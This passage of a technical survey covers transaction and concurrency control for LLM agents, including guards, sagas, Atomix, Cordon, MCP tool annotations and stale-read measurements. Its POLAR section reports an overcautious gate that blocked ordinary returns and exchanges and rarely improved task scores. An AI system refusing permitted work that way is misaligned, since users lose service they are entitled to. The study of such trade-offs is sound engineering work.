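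The version guard is reliable only if the system records which version the agent read. When the guard used the version number the model wrote in its request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models often wrote the wrong number, which sometimes matched the new version by chance.

The predicate guard's weakness is that someone has to write down every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as another job starting to use a file the agent is about to delete. The predicate guard missed all five, while the two cruder guards caught three of them. Blocking on any change wastes a lot of work, but it offers some protection against problems nobody anticipated.

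Adding the missing condition may not be enough either. When the delete command also checked for other users of the file, the database still deleted the file in all 100 trials where another transaction was adding a reference at the same time, because the check had read the state from before that transaction committed. Making both transactions lock the file's record first solved the problem.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from CoAgent's, proposes a more selective response called ATR. It records the conditions that justify an action and, when something changes, rechecks only those affected. In the paper's example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and waits for approval.

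| Change during the wait | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The limit falls to 90 pounds | Keep the refund as planned |
| The customer's display name changes | Refresh the name and keep the refund |
| A correction shows the product was not defective | Make the agent plan again |
| The limit falls to 50 pounds | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

In 210,000 runs, ATR gave the intended response every time. A system that replanned after every version change discarded all 84,000 actions that were still valid. However, the runs repeat only 15 cases, and the same business rules determined both ATR's conditions and the correct answers. The result shows that the program follows its rules, but it is little evidence of whether people or models can write the right rules for real tasks. When Lyu, Ren and colleagues randomly removed the one critical link between a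 fact and an action in 10 percent of unsafe cases, ATR released 9.97 percent of the unsafe actions.

ATR also depends on checks by the system that carries out the action. In one test, the refund limit changed just after ATR had checked it. All 100 refunds went through when the database checked only that the order was unchanged, and none did when it also checked the policy's version.

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) addresses cases where the agent doesn't know the current facts. Its system lists possible states of the world, keeps the plausible ones, and releases an action only if it would be safe in all of them. If an old memory describes a folder as temporary but the folder may since have become shared, the system checks who owns it before deleting anything. If checks don't settle the matter, the system waits, asks for help or declines.

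In a simulation, acting on the most plausible state was unsafe in 41.2 percent of cases. SafeCommit was unsafe in 2.6 percent and completed 97.4 percent of tasks. When it couldn't make checks, it was just as safe but completed only 44.7 percent. SafeCommit fails when the true state isn't on the list. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true state out about 10 percent of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 percent.

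### Classifying actions in advance

Grading also requires someone to decide which actions need the strictest treatment. *Revisable by Design* treats this as manageable, arguing that a task's reversibility depends on its tools and is known before the task starts.

The data in *Can You Undo It?* give reason for doubt. Its registry sorts 536 tools into five classes, from those with no effect to those with irreversible effects. Developers often attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive" to their tools, and for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the hints implied a different class from the registry's. When one of the registry's creators reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, the review matched the registry for only 75 of 148 tools and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than the registry had. One assisted review isn't enough to establish how accurate the labels are,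 but it shows that the classes leave considerable room for interpretation. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change before someone undid it.

The same action can also be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. In experiments for *Can You Undo It?*, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Undoing a Git commit worked in ordinary cases but lost information if a merge was in progress. Restoring an old copy of a file removed the agent's mistake along with a colleague's later work. MemTX gives each tool a fixed label, and Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't represent a refund that becomes irreversible only when the payment settles.

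Refusing an irreversible action can be a bad decision even when the system has labeled the action correctly. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scored actions from 0 to 1 using handwritten rules about how to undo them, and blocked any below 0.8. Across six models and three customer-service settings, this improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations. In the retail setting, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that the customer may have wanted.

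The detailed scores may not have helped much even where POLAR did well. For one model on airline tasks, the full system raised the score by 0.080, while a version that lacked most of the undo rules and refused nearly every change raised it by 0.087. A better use of the label is to decide how much evidence an action needs. A customer's return should go ahead once the system has confirmed the order and the request, even if nobody can undo it.

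Reversibility doesn't determine how much harm a mistake would do, either. Wang and colleagues note that where a system has no built-in measure of harm, someone has to set the harm values by hand, and a poor choice changes when the system acts or declines without anyone noticing. Their system also can't check a fact it failed to identify as relevant.

A cautious default is to treat every unclassified tool as irreversible, as the classifier in *Can You Undo It?* does. But detailed classes may not spare people many interruptions. When the paper applied its gate to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The gate caught more of the actions linked to attacks, 29 of 29 compared with 18, but only because it treated reading web pages as a possible way to leak data. For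 many systems, it may be enough to treat every write as risky at first, then make exceptions for actions that someone has tested undoing.

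## The case for controlling external effects rather than reads

Trofimov and Novikov focus on the point where a message, a payment or an order leaves the system, rather than on reads, because a database can discard a value that somebody read too early but can't undo an email that someone has already seen.

### Sagas and their assumptions

Sagas let partial results out on purpose and repair them later. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed them because long transactions held on to database resources and delayed shorter ones. If a saga with steps T1 to Tn stops after step Tj, the system runs the compensating transactions for the finished steps, Cj to C1, in reverse order:

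`T1 ... Tj Cj ... C1`

Garcia-Molina and Salem require j to be smaller than n, so the last step never needs compensation. An agent can use this to protect the traveller's 1,500 euros by booking the refundable 700 euro hotel first and the non-refundable flight last. When it finds that a 900 euro flight would exceed the budget, it cancels the hotel and loses nothing. This works for only one irreversible step, and the agent can't save time by booking in parallel.

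*ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992), a formal framework for describing different kinds of transactions, expresses the rules of a saga as dependencies. A compensating transaction can begin only after its step has committed, and it must commit if the saga aborts. Agents' tools can break both rules. When a call times out, the agent doesn't know whether the step committed, so it can't tell whether compensation may begin. Compensation can also fail, as when an airline refuses a refund.

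Some effects cannot be compensated. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) puts public leaks and irreversible transfers in this group and requires a hard gate or approval for them.

### Eight anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov use an effect history to describe what can go wrong. The history records what happened in the world separately from the runtime's information about it. For example, the runtime may be unable to determine whether a payment went through. They identify eight anomalies in three families.

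| Family | Anomaly | What happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | One operation takes effect twice | A tool that recognizes repeated requests |
| Uncertainty | Missing committed effect | A workflow commits without an effect it needed | A reliable way to check the outcome |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The runtime compensates for an action without knowing whether it happened | Checking the outcome first |
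| Workflow | Uncompensated residue | An aborted workflow leaves an effect behind | Staging, or a compensation that works |
| Workflow | Premature externalization | An effect that may not survive gets out before the workflow ends | A price quote, a trial run or a hold that expires |
| Workflow | Contaminated speculation | A committed effect depends on one that is later withdrawn | Tracking dependencies and delaying the commit |
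| Interaction | Conflicting externalization | Independent workflows change one resource, and the result may depend on the order | A mediator that puts the changes in order |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction survives after the effect that caused it is withdrawn | Control over who sees the effect, and when |

The uncertainty anomalies are the three mistakes a runtime can make after losing a reply. Suppose an agent tries to pay an invoice and gets no confirmation. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment worked, it may complete an order that nobody has paid for. If it requests a refund to be safe, it may receive money for a payment that never happened. A refund tool that first checks for the original payment avoids this last mistake.

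Databases lose replies too, but their participants run a recovery protocol that eventually settles the outcome. An independent tool usually has none, so the outcome stays unknown unless the tool offers a way to check it or repeat the request safely.

Trofimov and Novikov conjecture, but haven't proved, that every loss of control their model can represent belongs to one of the three families. The model leaves out planning mistakes and bad reads, so a workflow could avoid all eight anomalies and still book a flight for the wrong day because the traveller had changed the date.

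### Contaminated speculation and phantom compensation

Contaminated speculation is the external counterpart of a dirty read. In the earlier example of the invitations, branch b1 of a workflow reserves room R while branch b2 sends invitations that name it:

`reserve(b1, R) invite(b2, R) commit(b2) abort(b1) cancel(b1, R)`

The workflow keeps b2 and drops b1, so the invitations name a room that nobody has reserved. This resembles Adya's aborted read, but here the dependency passes through an external action. Even if the agent can send a correction, the guests have already been told the wrong room.

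The runtime has to delay the invitations themselves, because delaying b2's commit, the database remedy for a dirty read, wouldn't keep them out of the guests' inboxes. It also has to detect that the invitations depend on the reservation, which is hard when the room's name has passed through a model's context into the text of an email.

Phantom compensation is harder to prevent because the reaction comes from outside the system. In the earlier supplier example, the withdrawal succeeds completely, but the supplier has already acted on the offer. This differs from uncompensated residue, where the compensation is missing or fails. The only general protection is to control whether and when the supplier sees the offer.

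### Four limits on black-box tools

A black-box tool is one the runtime can call but can't inspect. Trofimov and Novikov argue that four guarantees are impossible with such tools unless the tools, or something that mediates between them, provide more support. They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work.

If a tool's reply is unclear and the tool gives the runtime no way to settle the outcome, no runtime can safely finish every workflow. Repeating the call risks a duplicate effect, committing risks a missing one, and compensating risks offsetting an effect that never happened. Aborting without compensation risks leaving an effect behind. Waiting avoids these risks but leaves the workflow unfinished.

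Evidence from the tool can also be misleading. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search that finds no payment doesn't prove that the payment failed, because the request may still be in progress. Some services let the caller attach an identifier, called an idempotency key, which the service uses to ignore repeats of the same request. Even then, a retry is safe only until the key expires.

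Two language models attempted simulated tasks with unclear outcomes. A safety check blocked unsafe actions in every run, and in half of the runs the model also saw a planner's recommendation for the next step. The models reached a safe completion that the available evidence could confirm in 30 of 58 runs with the recommendation and in 9 of 58 without it. Better decisions clearly help, but almost half of the runs with the recommendation still lacked a confirmed safe completion. The planner also had a list of every way the tools might behave, which a real agent wouldn't have.

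When two irreversible effects conflict and their order matters, a system also cannot undo them and reapply them in a better order. It has to prevent the conflict by making one action wait for the other.

Compensation also fails once an outsider has reacted, as the supplier did, because the runtime can withdraw its own effect but cannot control the reaction.

Finally, a runtime can't release several irreversible effects on different tools as a single unit. If it crashes between two payments, it can't take back the first and may be unable to complete the second. Databases solve this with a protocol in which every participant must guarantee that it can commit before any of them commits. The tools would have to support such a protocol, and ordinary email servers and web services don't.

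### Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates running a tool from making its effects final. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of code that names the resources a call touches and classifies the call's effect.

- Reversible actions, such as refundable bookings, run at once. If the transaction aborts, Atomix compensates for them in reverse order.
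- Bufferable actions, such as writing local files, wait in a staging area until commit.
- Irreversible actions, such as sending emails or transferring money, wait at a gate until commit. In the meantime, the agent receives only a notice that the action is queued.

A transaction goes through these steps.

1. The adapters record what the transaction reads and what effects it may have.
2. Once no calls are outstanding, the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, seals the transaction. Nobody can add reads or effects after that, and any attempt to do so aborts the transaction.
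3. Atomix waits until earlier transactions that use the same resources have finished.
4. It checks that nothing the transaction read has changed, and runs any further checks that the developers have supplied.
5. It then commits and releases the waiting effects, or aborts and discards them.

To know when earlier work has finished, Atomix numbers the transactions and keeps a counter called a frontier for each resource. A transaction with number e can commit only when

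`frontier(r) >= e` for every resource r that it read or may affect.

The orchestrator raises a resource's frontier to e only after every transaction numbered below e that uses the resource has committed or aborted. Suppose the trip agent's transaction is number 4, the meetings agent's is number 5, and both use the traveller's budget. The meetings agent's payment waits until the trip agent's transaction commits or aborts. If that transaction changed the budget, Atomix aborts the meetings agent's transaction and retries it with the new amount. An agent that uses a different budget doesn't have to wait.

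Atomix could have saved the traveller's 900 euros. If the flight's adapter classified a non-refundable ticket as irreversible, Atomix would hold the purchase while the hotel booking went ahead. A budget check before commit would find a total of 1,600 euros, so Atomix would cancel the hotel and discard the ticket request. But somebody has to write that check. In a test with 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all 22 when nothing checked their content, and none when a check was in place.

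### What the Atomix experiments found

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested recovery from failed tool calls. They gave GPT-4.1 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of requests such as returns and exchanges, and made calls fail at random. They counted a success as clean only if it left no duplicate effects or unfinished repairs. When each call had a 30 percent chance of failing, Atomix completed 57 percent of tasks cleanly. Checkpoint replay, which restores a workflow's saved state and runs it again, completed 53 percent, and the six other methods completed between 0 and 7 percent.

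The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay was not statistically significant, even in a larger test of 114 runs. The samples were also small enough for chance to affect the scores. Atomix scored 73 percent when 10 percent of calls failed but 60 percent when none did, though the test without failures had only ten tasks.

The two methods differed much more when the workflow sent emails. The researchers made transactions abort for five reasons, including a failed tool, an outdated read and a timeout, and ran 100 trials for each.

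| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction system | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with emails wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method in the comparison delivered all 500 intended emails. Try-Confirm-Cancel, in which a tool makes a provisional reservation and later confirms or cancels it, did as well as Atomix, and so did locks with a log. The experiment is therefore good evidence for holding back irreversible actions, whichever system does it. Atomix's advantage is that it needs less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with 50 and 30 for the two alternatives.

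The last row shows how much depends on accurate labels. A label that covers too many resources only makes transactions wait longer than necessary, but mistakes can get through if it covers too few or treats an irreversible action as reversible.

Another experiment weakens the argument that only effects matter. Four agents worked on the same retail orders, and some tried to cancel an order while others changed its address. With no transaction system, there were about five conflicting changes per run. With Atomix, there were none in 100 runs. When the researchers turned off read registration, conflicts rose again to 4.8 per run. Atomix can release an effect at the right time only if it has a record of what the agent read before deciding on that effect.

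Atomix also lets some effects become visible before commit. It makes refundable bookings immediately, so the hotel can see a booking and react to it before the trip is final.

### Cordon

A harmful effect can look harmless when each call is checked separately. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage, reads logs containing an API key, summarizes them, and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Reading logs and telling the team what happened are both normal, but together they may disclose the key. Cordon therefore checks the whole task before releasing any of its external effects.

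It does this in three stages.

1. Prepare: Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy called shadow state and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It also records how each result led to the next, for example from the log to the summary to the Slack message.
2. Validate: Cordon checks the complete record against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorized recipient, even if the final message no longer contains the secret's exact text. Another limits a person's approval to one action, recipient and period of time.
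3. Commit or abort: if the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes to the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

Before committing, Cordon saves a list of the changes and messages so that it can recover from a crash. It can then safely finish or discard local changes, but if a message may already have gone out, Cordon doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed. This avoids duplicates, but somebody may have to find out whether the message was sent.

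Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows built by combining five kinds of risk with nine kinds of existing defence. The risks included leaking secrets, changing sensitive settings and deleting large numbers of files. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and no protection, all 45 workflows caused the harmful effect. Versions of the existing defences stopped 14 before commit, detected five only afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

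The researchers designed these workflows around risks that appear across several steps, which suits Cordon. They also adapted the defences from existing approaches themselves, so the result of 14 out of 45 is weak evidence of how well commercial products work. The results do show that the decisive evidence can be spread over several calls. In one case, a routine-looking helper command secretly wrote to the settings that control remote access to a computer. The write was not visible in the request, but it appeared in Cordon's shadow state.

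A system that blocked everything would also score 45 out of 45, but Cordon still let agents do ordinary work. On selected tasks from τ-bench, agents scored 90.0 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it, a difference within normal variation. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, they scored 100 percent either way.

Cordon's local rollback restored the files in all 15 trials with scripted failures, so the agent could continue each time. The rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds. Resetting the files with Git and removing leftovers worked in 12 of the trials, and failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

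The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon, 31.4 seconds with Cordon when a person approved every flagged action, and 23.6 seconds when the person rejected them. The last figure is lower because Cordon ended the dangerous workflows early, so it doesn't show that Cordon makes safe tasks faster.

### Which anomalies the two systems cover

Trofimov and Novikov compared their catalog with what each system is designed to do.

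| Anomaly | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | Partly | Partly |
| Missing committed effect | No | No |
| Orphaned compensation | Partly | Partly |
| Uncompensated residue | Yes | Yes |
| Premature externalization | Yes | Partly |
| Contaminated speculation | Yes | No |
| Conflicting externalization | Partly | No |
| Phantom compensation | No | No |

The table is based on the systems' stated aims and assumptions, and some entries are generous. Both systems leave residue if a compensation fails. Atomix gets full marks for premature externalization, even though it releases refundable bookings before the workflow ends and those bookings may later be cancelled.

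Neither system prevents missing effects, because neither can release several irreversible actions as a unit. If Atomix sends one payment and the next keeps failing, it stops and records which one went through, and an operator then has to resolve the rest.

### What tools declare

Both systems need to know how each tool behaves, and developers currently supply most of that information by hand for each system. Tools could instead declare it through a shared interface. The most obvious candidate is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which many agents use to call tools from different providers. It has four optional fields for describing a tool's behaviour:

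- read-only: whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged;
- destructive: whether its changes may destroy something rather than only add to it;
- idempotent: whether repeating the same call is safe;
- open-world: whether the tool deals with outside parties or systems.

Trofimov and Novikov collected these fields from the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. They asked 9,234 remote servers for their lists of tools, without running any of the tools. Of these servers, 4,838 listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. One publisher, pipeworx-io, accounted for 45 percent of the tools and had filled in all four fields for every one.

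| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one field filled in | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four fields filled in | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| Destructive field filled in where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The overall figures overstate how careful most developers are. Almost half of the tools have no annotations when the largest publisher is excluded. The destructive field is particularly uninformative because it means nothing for a read-only tool, and many of the tools that have it are read-only.

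Complete annotations wouldn't solve the problem either. The idempotent field can mark a call as safe to repeat, but it provides no key for identifying the repeated request. The open-world field shows that a tool reaches external systems, but not which resource it affects or whether the order of two calls matters. No field specifies how to check an outcome, compensate for an action, hold it back, trace what depends on it or control who sees it. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the annotations can't fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out the eight anomalies.

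A revision of MCP in November 2025 added experimental "tasks", which give the caller a reference number for checking on a request. This helps with lost replies, but the reply containing the reference number can get lost too.

The census covers only what reachable servers declare. Some tools probably ignore duplicate requests without declaring it, but a runtime that relies on the annotations can't make use of that behavior.

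Adding more fields may not be the answer, because a runtime can't verify that a declaration is true. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog post about the annotations describes all four fields as hints that clients should distrust unless they trust the server. It argues that guarantees belong in a part of the system that can enforce them. The objection is reasonable, because a false promise that an order can be cancelled would be worse than no promise. A runtime that relied on it would place the order too early.

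Mraz and colleagues want outside services to provide functions that an orchestrator can call to stage, check and reverse an action. This would help far more than a label, but it would require airlines, banks and suppliers to change their systems. It isn't clear what they would gain from, for example, letting somebody else's agent hold a seat while it decides.

### When an agent has to act in order to learn

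Holding back effects doesn't suit every task. An agent negotiating a price must make an offer to find out what a supplier will accept. If Atomix held the offer until the negotiation ended, the supplier would never see it and the negotiation would never start. An agent can get information from a price quote instead of a purchase, but it has no similar substitute for an offer. Trofimov and Novikov accept this objection and conclude that compensation is sometimes the best protection available.

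Smaller transactions can help. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that a transaction cover one phase of an agent's work rather than a whole long workflow. Each offer could then be its own transaction. The system would check the price and the agent's authority, send the offer, and let the agent read the reply before preparing the next offer.

This makes each offer final as soon as the agent sends it. The check must therefore establish whether the company would honour the offer even if the rest of its plan fell through. If it wouldn't, the company can make the offer non-binding or give it an early expiry date. But a supplier who orders materials before the company changes its mind will still be left with them.

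## How often these failures occur and what preventing them costs

Whether strict isolation is worth its overhead depends on how often agents act on unfinished or outdated state, and how much harm results. Most available measurements concern committed values that changed after an agent read them. There is much less evidence on agents that read work somebody later withdrew.

### How often agents act on outdated values

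Khan ran three small workloads in AutoGen with GPT-4o and counted the sessions with at least one stale generation. A stale generation occurs when an agent writes a result based on a value that changed while the agent was working.

- Edit-review: an editor and a reviewer both read a document, and then each writes to it.
- Plan-execute: a planner writes a plan, then an executor reads it and writes a result.
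- Triage: a reporter writes a support ticket, a triager sets its priority, and an engineer reads both and writes a resolution.

A second run repeated the workloads without protection, with locking, and with a form of snapshot isolation that also checks reads at commit. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 100 sessions that had a stale generation.

| Workload | Unprotected, first run | Unprotected, second run | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
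|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-review | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan-execute | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triage | 35 | 33 | 0 | 3 |

Khan designed the two extremes to check that the detector could tell safe workloads from unsafe ones. In edit-review, both agents have to read the document before either writes, so one of them is always out of date. In plan-execute, the agents take turns, and the single failure probably came from an agent that reread something out of turn. Only triage left much to chance, because the result depended on the order in which the agents called their tools. None of the three rates is an estimate of how often these failures happen in real systems.

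The 3 percent that remained under snapshot isolation came from the gap described earlier. The triager wrote nothing to the shared memory, so the runtime didn't check its reads and reported no error in any of the three sessions.

Khan also built six scenarios modelled on LangGraph and AutoGen's published examples for developers. The five in which agents shared no changeable state produced no stale generations in 500 sessions. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and 90 of 100 sessions produced stale generations. Khan concedes that this contrast follows largely from the definition, since agents can't read an outdated shared value if they share no values. But the sixth scenario does show that a common design produces stale generations most of the time, even when it wasn't built to do so.

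The S-Bus experiments had similar results. Khan had four agents plan a data pipeline, with each agent writing one part and reading all four. When the store didn't check for outdated reads, 590 of 639 commits (92 percent) relied on an old version of another agent's part. With the check on, none of 638 did, but the store rejected about 15 attempts for every 16 it accepted. Each rejected agent had to read again and retry.

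The best evidence on withdrawn work comes from Khan, who ran 200 sessions on each of three models. In each session, a planner commits a plan for a support ticket, an executor reads it and commits a result, and a supervisor decides whether to retract the plan. The supervisors retracted 120 plans in all. The executor's result remained after the retraction in all 120 sessions without protection, and in none at Khan's level L2, which withdraws whatever depended on a withdrawn operation.

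Both results follow from the design, because the executor always reads the plan. The rate at which supervisors changed course is more informative. They never did so with Claude Haiku 4.5, but did in 15.5 percent of sessions with GPT-4o-mini and 44.5 percent with Llama 3.2. A failure that never happens with one model can therefore happen in almost half of sessions with another. L2 also left a fifth of all sessions without a surviving result from the executor.

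### When an outdated value does harm

An outdated value matters only if it changes what the agent does. Khan gave agents the same context twice, once with the old value and once with the new one, and compared their decisions. In a controlled task, the agent chose one of three priorities for a ticket, and its decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. Khan's other cases came from the recorded sessions.

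| Agent | Cases in which the new value changed the decision |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, judging the document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer, resolving the ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor, writing a definition | 0 of 100 |

In edit-review, then, only 43 of 143 detected stale generations made a difference. The reviewer had a perfect score, but in all the recorded cases the agent had read an item before anyone had written to it, so the reviewer was judging a blank document. A slightly outdated draft would probably have changed fewer reviews.

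Tests of whole outputs give even less support for strict isolation. In 600 S-Bus runs on software tasks, where each agent owned a separate part, a language model judged every final result coherent, whether or not the store rejected outdated reads. Because every result passed, these judgments can't show a difference between the two settings, so they are weak evidence that rejecting outdated reads was unnecessary.

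In another experiment, four agents worked on one shared item. The judge found corrupted results in 40.6 percent of runs when all four had fresh information, and in 29.1 percent when one kept working from an old copy. Khan suggests that agents with the same fresh text tended to propose the same changes, while the agent with the old copy did something different. Nobody has validated this judge against human reviewers, so the reversal may be due as much to how the judge scores results as to how the agents behave.

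These results contrast with the heavy losses in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where each answer depended directly on the changed sentence. Together, the studies suggest that the number of outdated reads is a poor measure of harm. For example, a payment that depends on a budget needs protection far more than a paragraph that mentions the budget.

### Failures in released software

Some of these failures occur in software already in use, including the lost update in deer-flow mentioned earlier. In May 2026, a user reported that a to-do list visible during a run disappeared when the run finished. A later step wrote an empty value to the list's field, and LangGraph, which deer-flow runs on, keeps only the last write by default. In Khan's reproduction, deer-flow's own merge function prevented the loss. But that function conflicted with another component that defined the same field differently,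 and removing the function brought the bug back. The issue was still open in June 2026.

Khan classes this as a lost update, but a later step can erase the list even if the steps run one at a time, so serializability wouldn't prevent the loss. The fix is a rule for combining the values.

Concurrent writes are more clearly lost in Letta, a system that gives agents lasting memory. Khan attached four agents to one memory block and asked them to add their next steps at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section.

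LangGraph's default behaviour can also cause a visible failure. If two parallel steps write to the same field and the developer hasn't specified how to combine the values, LangGraph stops with an error. Khan found 34 outside projects on GitHub with an issue or proposed change that mentioned this error. Developers do run into the problem, but the count doesn't measure what share of runs fail this way, and it excludes silent losses because they produce no error message.

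The reordering in LangGraph's tool runner, described earlier, depends on the model issuing several calls in one turn. GPT-4o-mini issued several calls in all 30 trials, and their effects came out of order in 22. Llama 3.2 did so in 3 of 30 trials and had 2 reorderings. Claude Haiku 4.5 always issued one call at a time, so it had none.

The reordering disappeared when Khan gave every simulated tool the same delay, and also when the runner waited for each call to finish before starting the next. Developers can't rely on a model to keep issuing one call at a time after an update, so the tool runner is the better place for the fix.

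None of this establishes a failure rate for deployed systems. Khan says so, and adds that finding one would require recording what happens inside them. Companies that run many agents may be able to collect such data. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its own version control system after finding Git's locks unworkable for hundreds of concurrent agents. Every change passes through the new system, so collisions first become visible there. It handles about 1,000 commits per second at its peak, compared with about 1,000 per hour for an earlier project on Git.

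### Concurrency failures and coordination failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues classified failures in recordings of multi-agent systems. Lyu and colleagues cite this broader audit as evidence of concurrency problems. They report that it attributes more than a third of failures to misalignment between agents, and they include in that category agents that act on the same resource without knowing about each other.

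Khan reads the audit differently. The audit's 14 kinds of failure include repeated steps and actions that don't match an agent's reasoning, and Khan found none that corresponds to a concurrency anomaly. One way to distinguish concurrency anomalies from other failures is to ask whether the failure would disappear if the agents ran one at a time. The failure involving the trial copy with the bad version would disappear, because either order gives the right result. An agent's failure to follow good advice from another agent would not, since it can ignore the advice even when nothing else is running.

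Khan also ran the stale-generation detector on the audit's public recordings, but could convert only 600 of the 1,242 to a suitable format. The detector found no cases in those 600, which puts the rate in that group below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. However, few of them contain the necessary pattern of one agent reading shared state before another changes it, and the detector checked only for stale generation. The result is good evidence against using the audit's misalignment figure as a rate of concurrency failures, but it provides little evidence about systems in which many agents edit the same files at once.

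Cursor's agents had both kinds of problem. They originally claimed tasks through a shared file protected by locks, but some failed to release their locks and others changed the file without taking one. Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected a write if the state had changed since the agent last read it, which was simpler and more robust. Even so, according to Cursor, the agents remained confused, and none took on the big tasks because nobody was in charge. An isolation level that stops agents from overwriting each other's claims still doesn't assign the difficult work to anyone.

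Yang and colleagues point out that current benchmarks can't distinguish failures caused by concurrency from those caused by a lack of ability, and recommend varying how often agents compete for the same state. If the failure rate rises with competition while the tasks stay the same, concurrency is the likely cause.

### What prevention cost in Khan's tests

Khan measured the cost of prevention over 1,800 sessions, half with GPT-4o and half with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshot isolation cost about the same as no protection on all three workloads with both models. Locking also added little cost on edit-review and plan-execute. On triage, it raised the average cost of a session from 0.32 to 0.52 cents with GPT-4o and from 1.24 to 2.77 cents with Claude. The median time with Claude also rose, from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds.

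The low token overhead on edit-review is misleading. In the baseline test, both methods prevented the stale generation by discarding the reviewer's commit in every session. The reviewer had already done its work, so the session used about as many tokens as before, but the review was lost. A team that wanted the review would have to spend more tokens on another one.

Khan's 8 percent figure for snapshot isolation also needs care because it comes from a smaller study of matched sessions, with 30 per method and workload, that found a clear increase in tokens only on plan-execute. The program randomly aborted each commit with 5 percent probability, so the figure partly reflects a rate that Khan chose.

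A further experiment gives a better guide, because it counted the cost of redoing aborted work. Khan varied the number of GPT-4o-mini agents and the number of items they competed for over 155 matched sessions. The extra tokens closely followed a straight line:

`extra tokens (%) = 0.1 + 108 × abort rate`

The abort rate is the number of aborts per operation, so each abort added slightly more tokens than one extra generation would. If one operation in ten aborts, token use rises by about 11 percent, and if nearly all of them abort once, it roughly doubles. Locking added almost no tokens, but Khan estimates that it made sessions several times longer when 16 agents competed for one item.

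### CoAgent's comparison

Lyu and colleagues found classical methods much more expensive. They took five office tasks from the WorkBench benchmark and five cluster-repair tasks from another benchmark, AIOpsLab, and wrote a conflicting task for each. Two DeepSeek V4 Flash agents worked on each pair, with ten trials per method. A trial counted as correct if the result matched what the agents would have produced working one at a time, in either order.

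The table shows averages over the ten pairs, along with the times for the cluster case with the trial copy.

| Method | Correctness | Speed compared with serial | Tokens compared with serial | Time in the cluster case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, one agent at a time | Reference | 1 | 1 | 50.2 s |
| Uncoordinated | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Two-phase locking | Far above uncoordinated | 1.04 | Substantially higher | 53.1 s |
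| Optimistic validation | Far above uncoordinated | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent's notices | Within 5% of serial | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s |

Locking failed to save time mainly because of deadlocks, in which each agent waits for a lock the other holds. Deadlocks occurred 0.81 times per trial. In the cluster case, both agents began by reading widely, so each held read locks on items the other needed to change. The system broke the deadlock after about 16 seconds by aborting the agent making the trial copy. That agent then had to wait for the repairs to finish before starting over.

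Under optimistic validation, the same agent worked without waiting but failed the final check and lost about 32 seconds of work. Redoing it took about 29 seconds, while the correction under CoAgent took 6.4 seconds.

The comparison puts the classical methods at some disadvantage because an aborted agent had to start over without being told which value had changed, although Yang and colleagues recommend giving it that information. An agent that knew that only one version number had changed might have finished its second attempt much faster. The experiment therefore shows that restarting without this information adds a lot of work, but not that every restart-based method must.

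Serial execution used the fewest tokens here and was the most reliable method, and CoAgent finished only about 29 percent sooner. For two agents repairing a live service, an occasional wrong result may well be worse than the wait. Parallel execution becomes more attractive with larger teams because it can save much more time. In a separate S-Bus test on tasks without conflicts, 16 agents took 99 seconds one after another and less than 6 seconds in parallel.

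### Why the two sets of results differ

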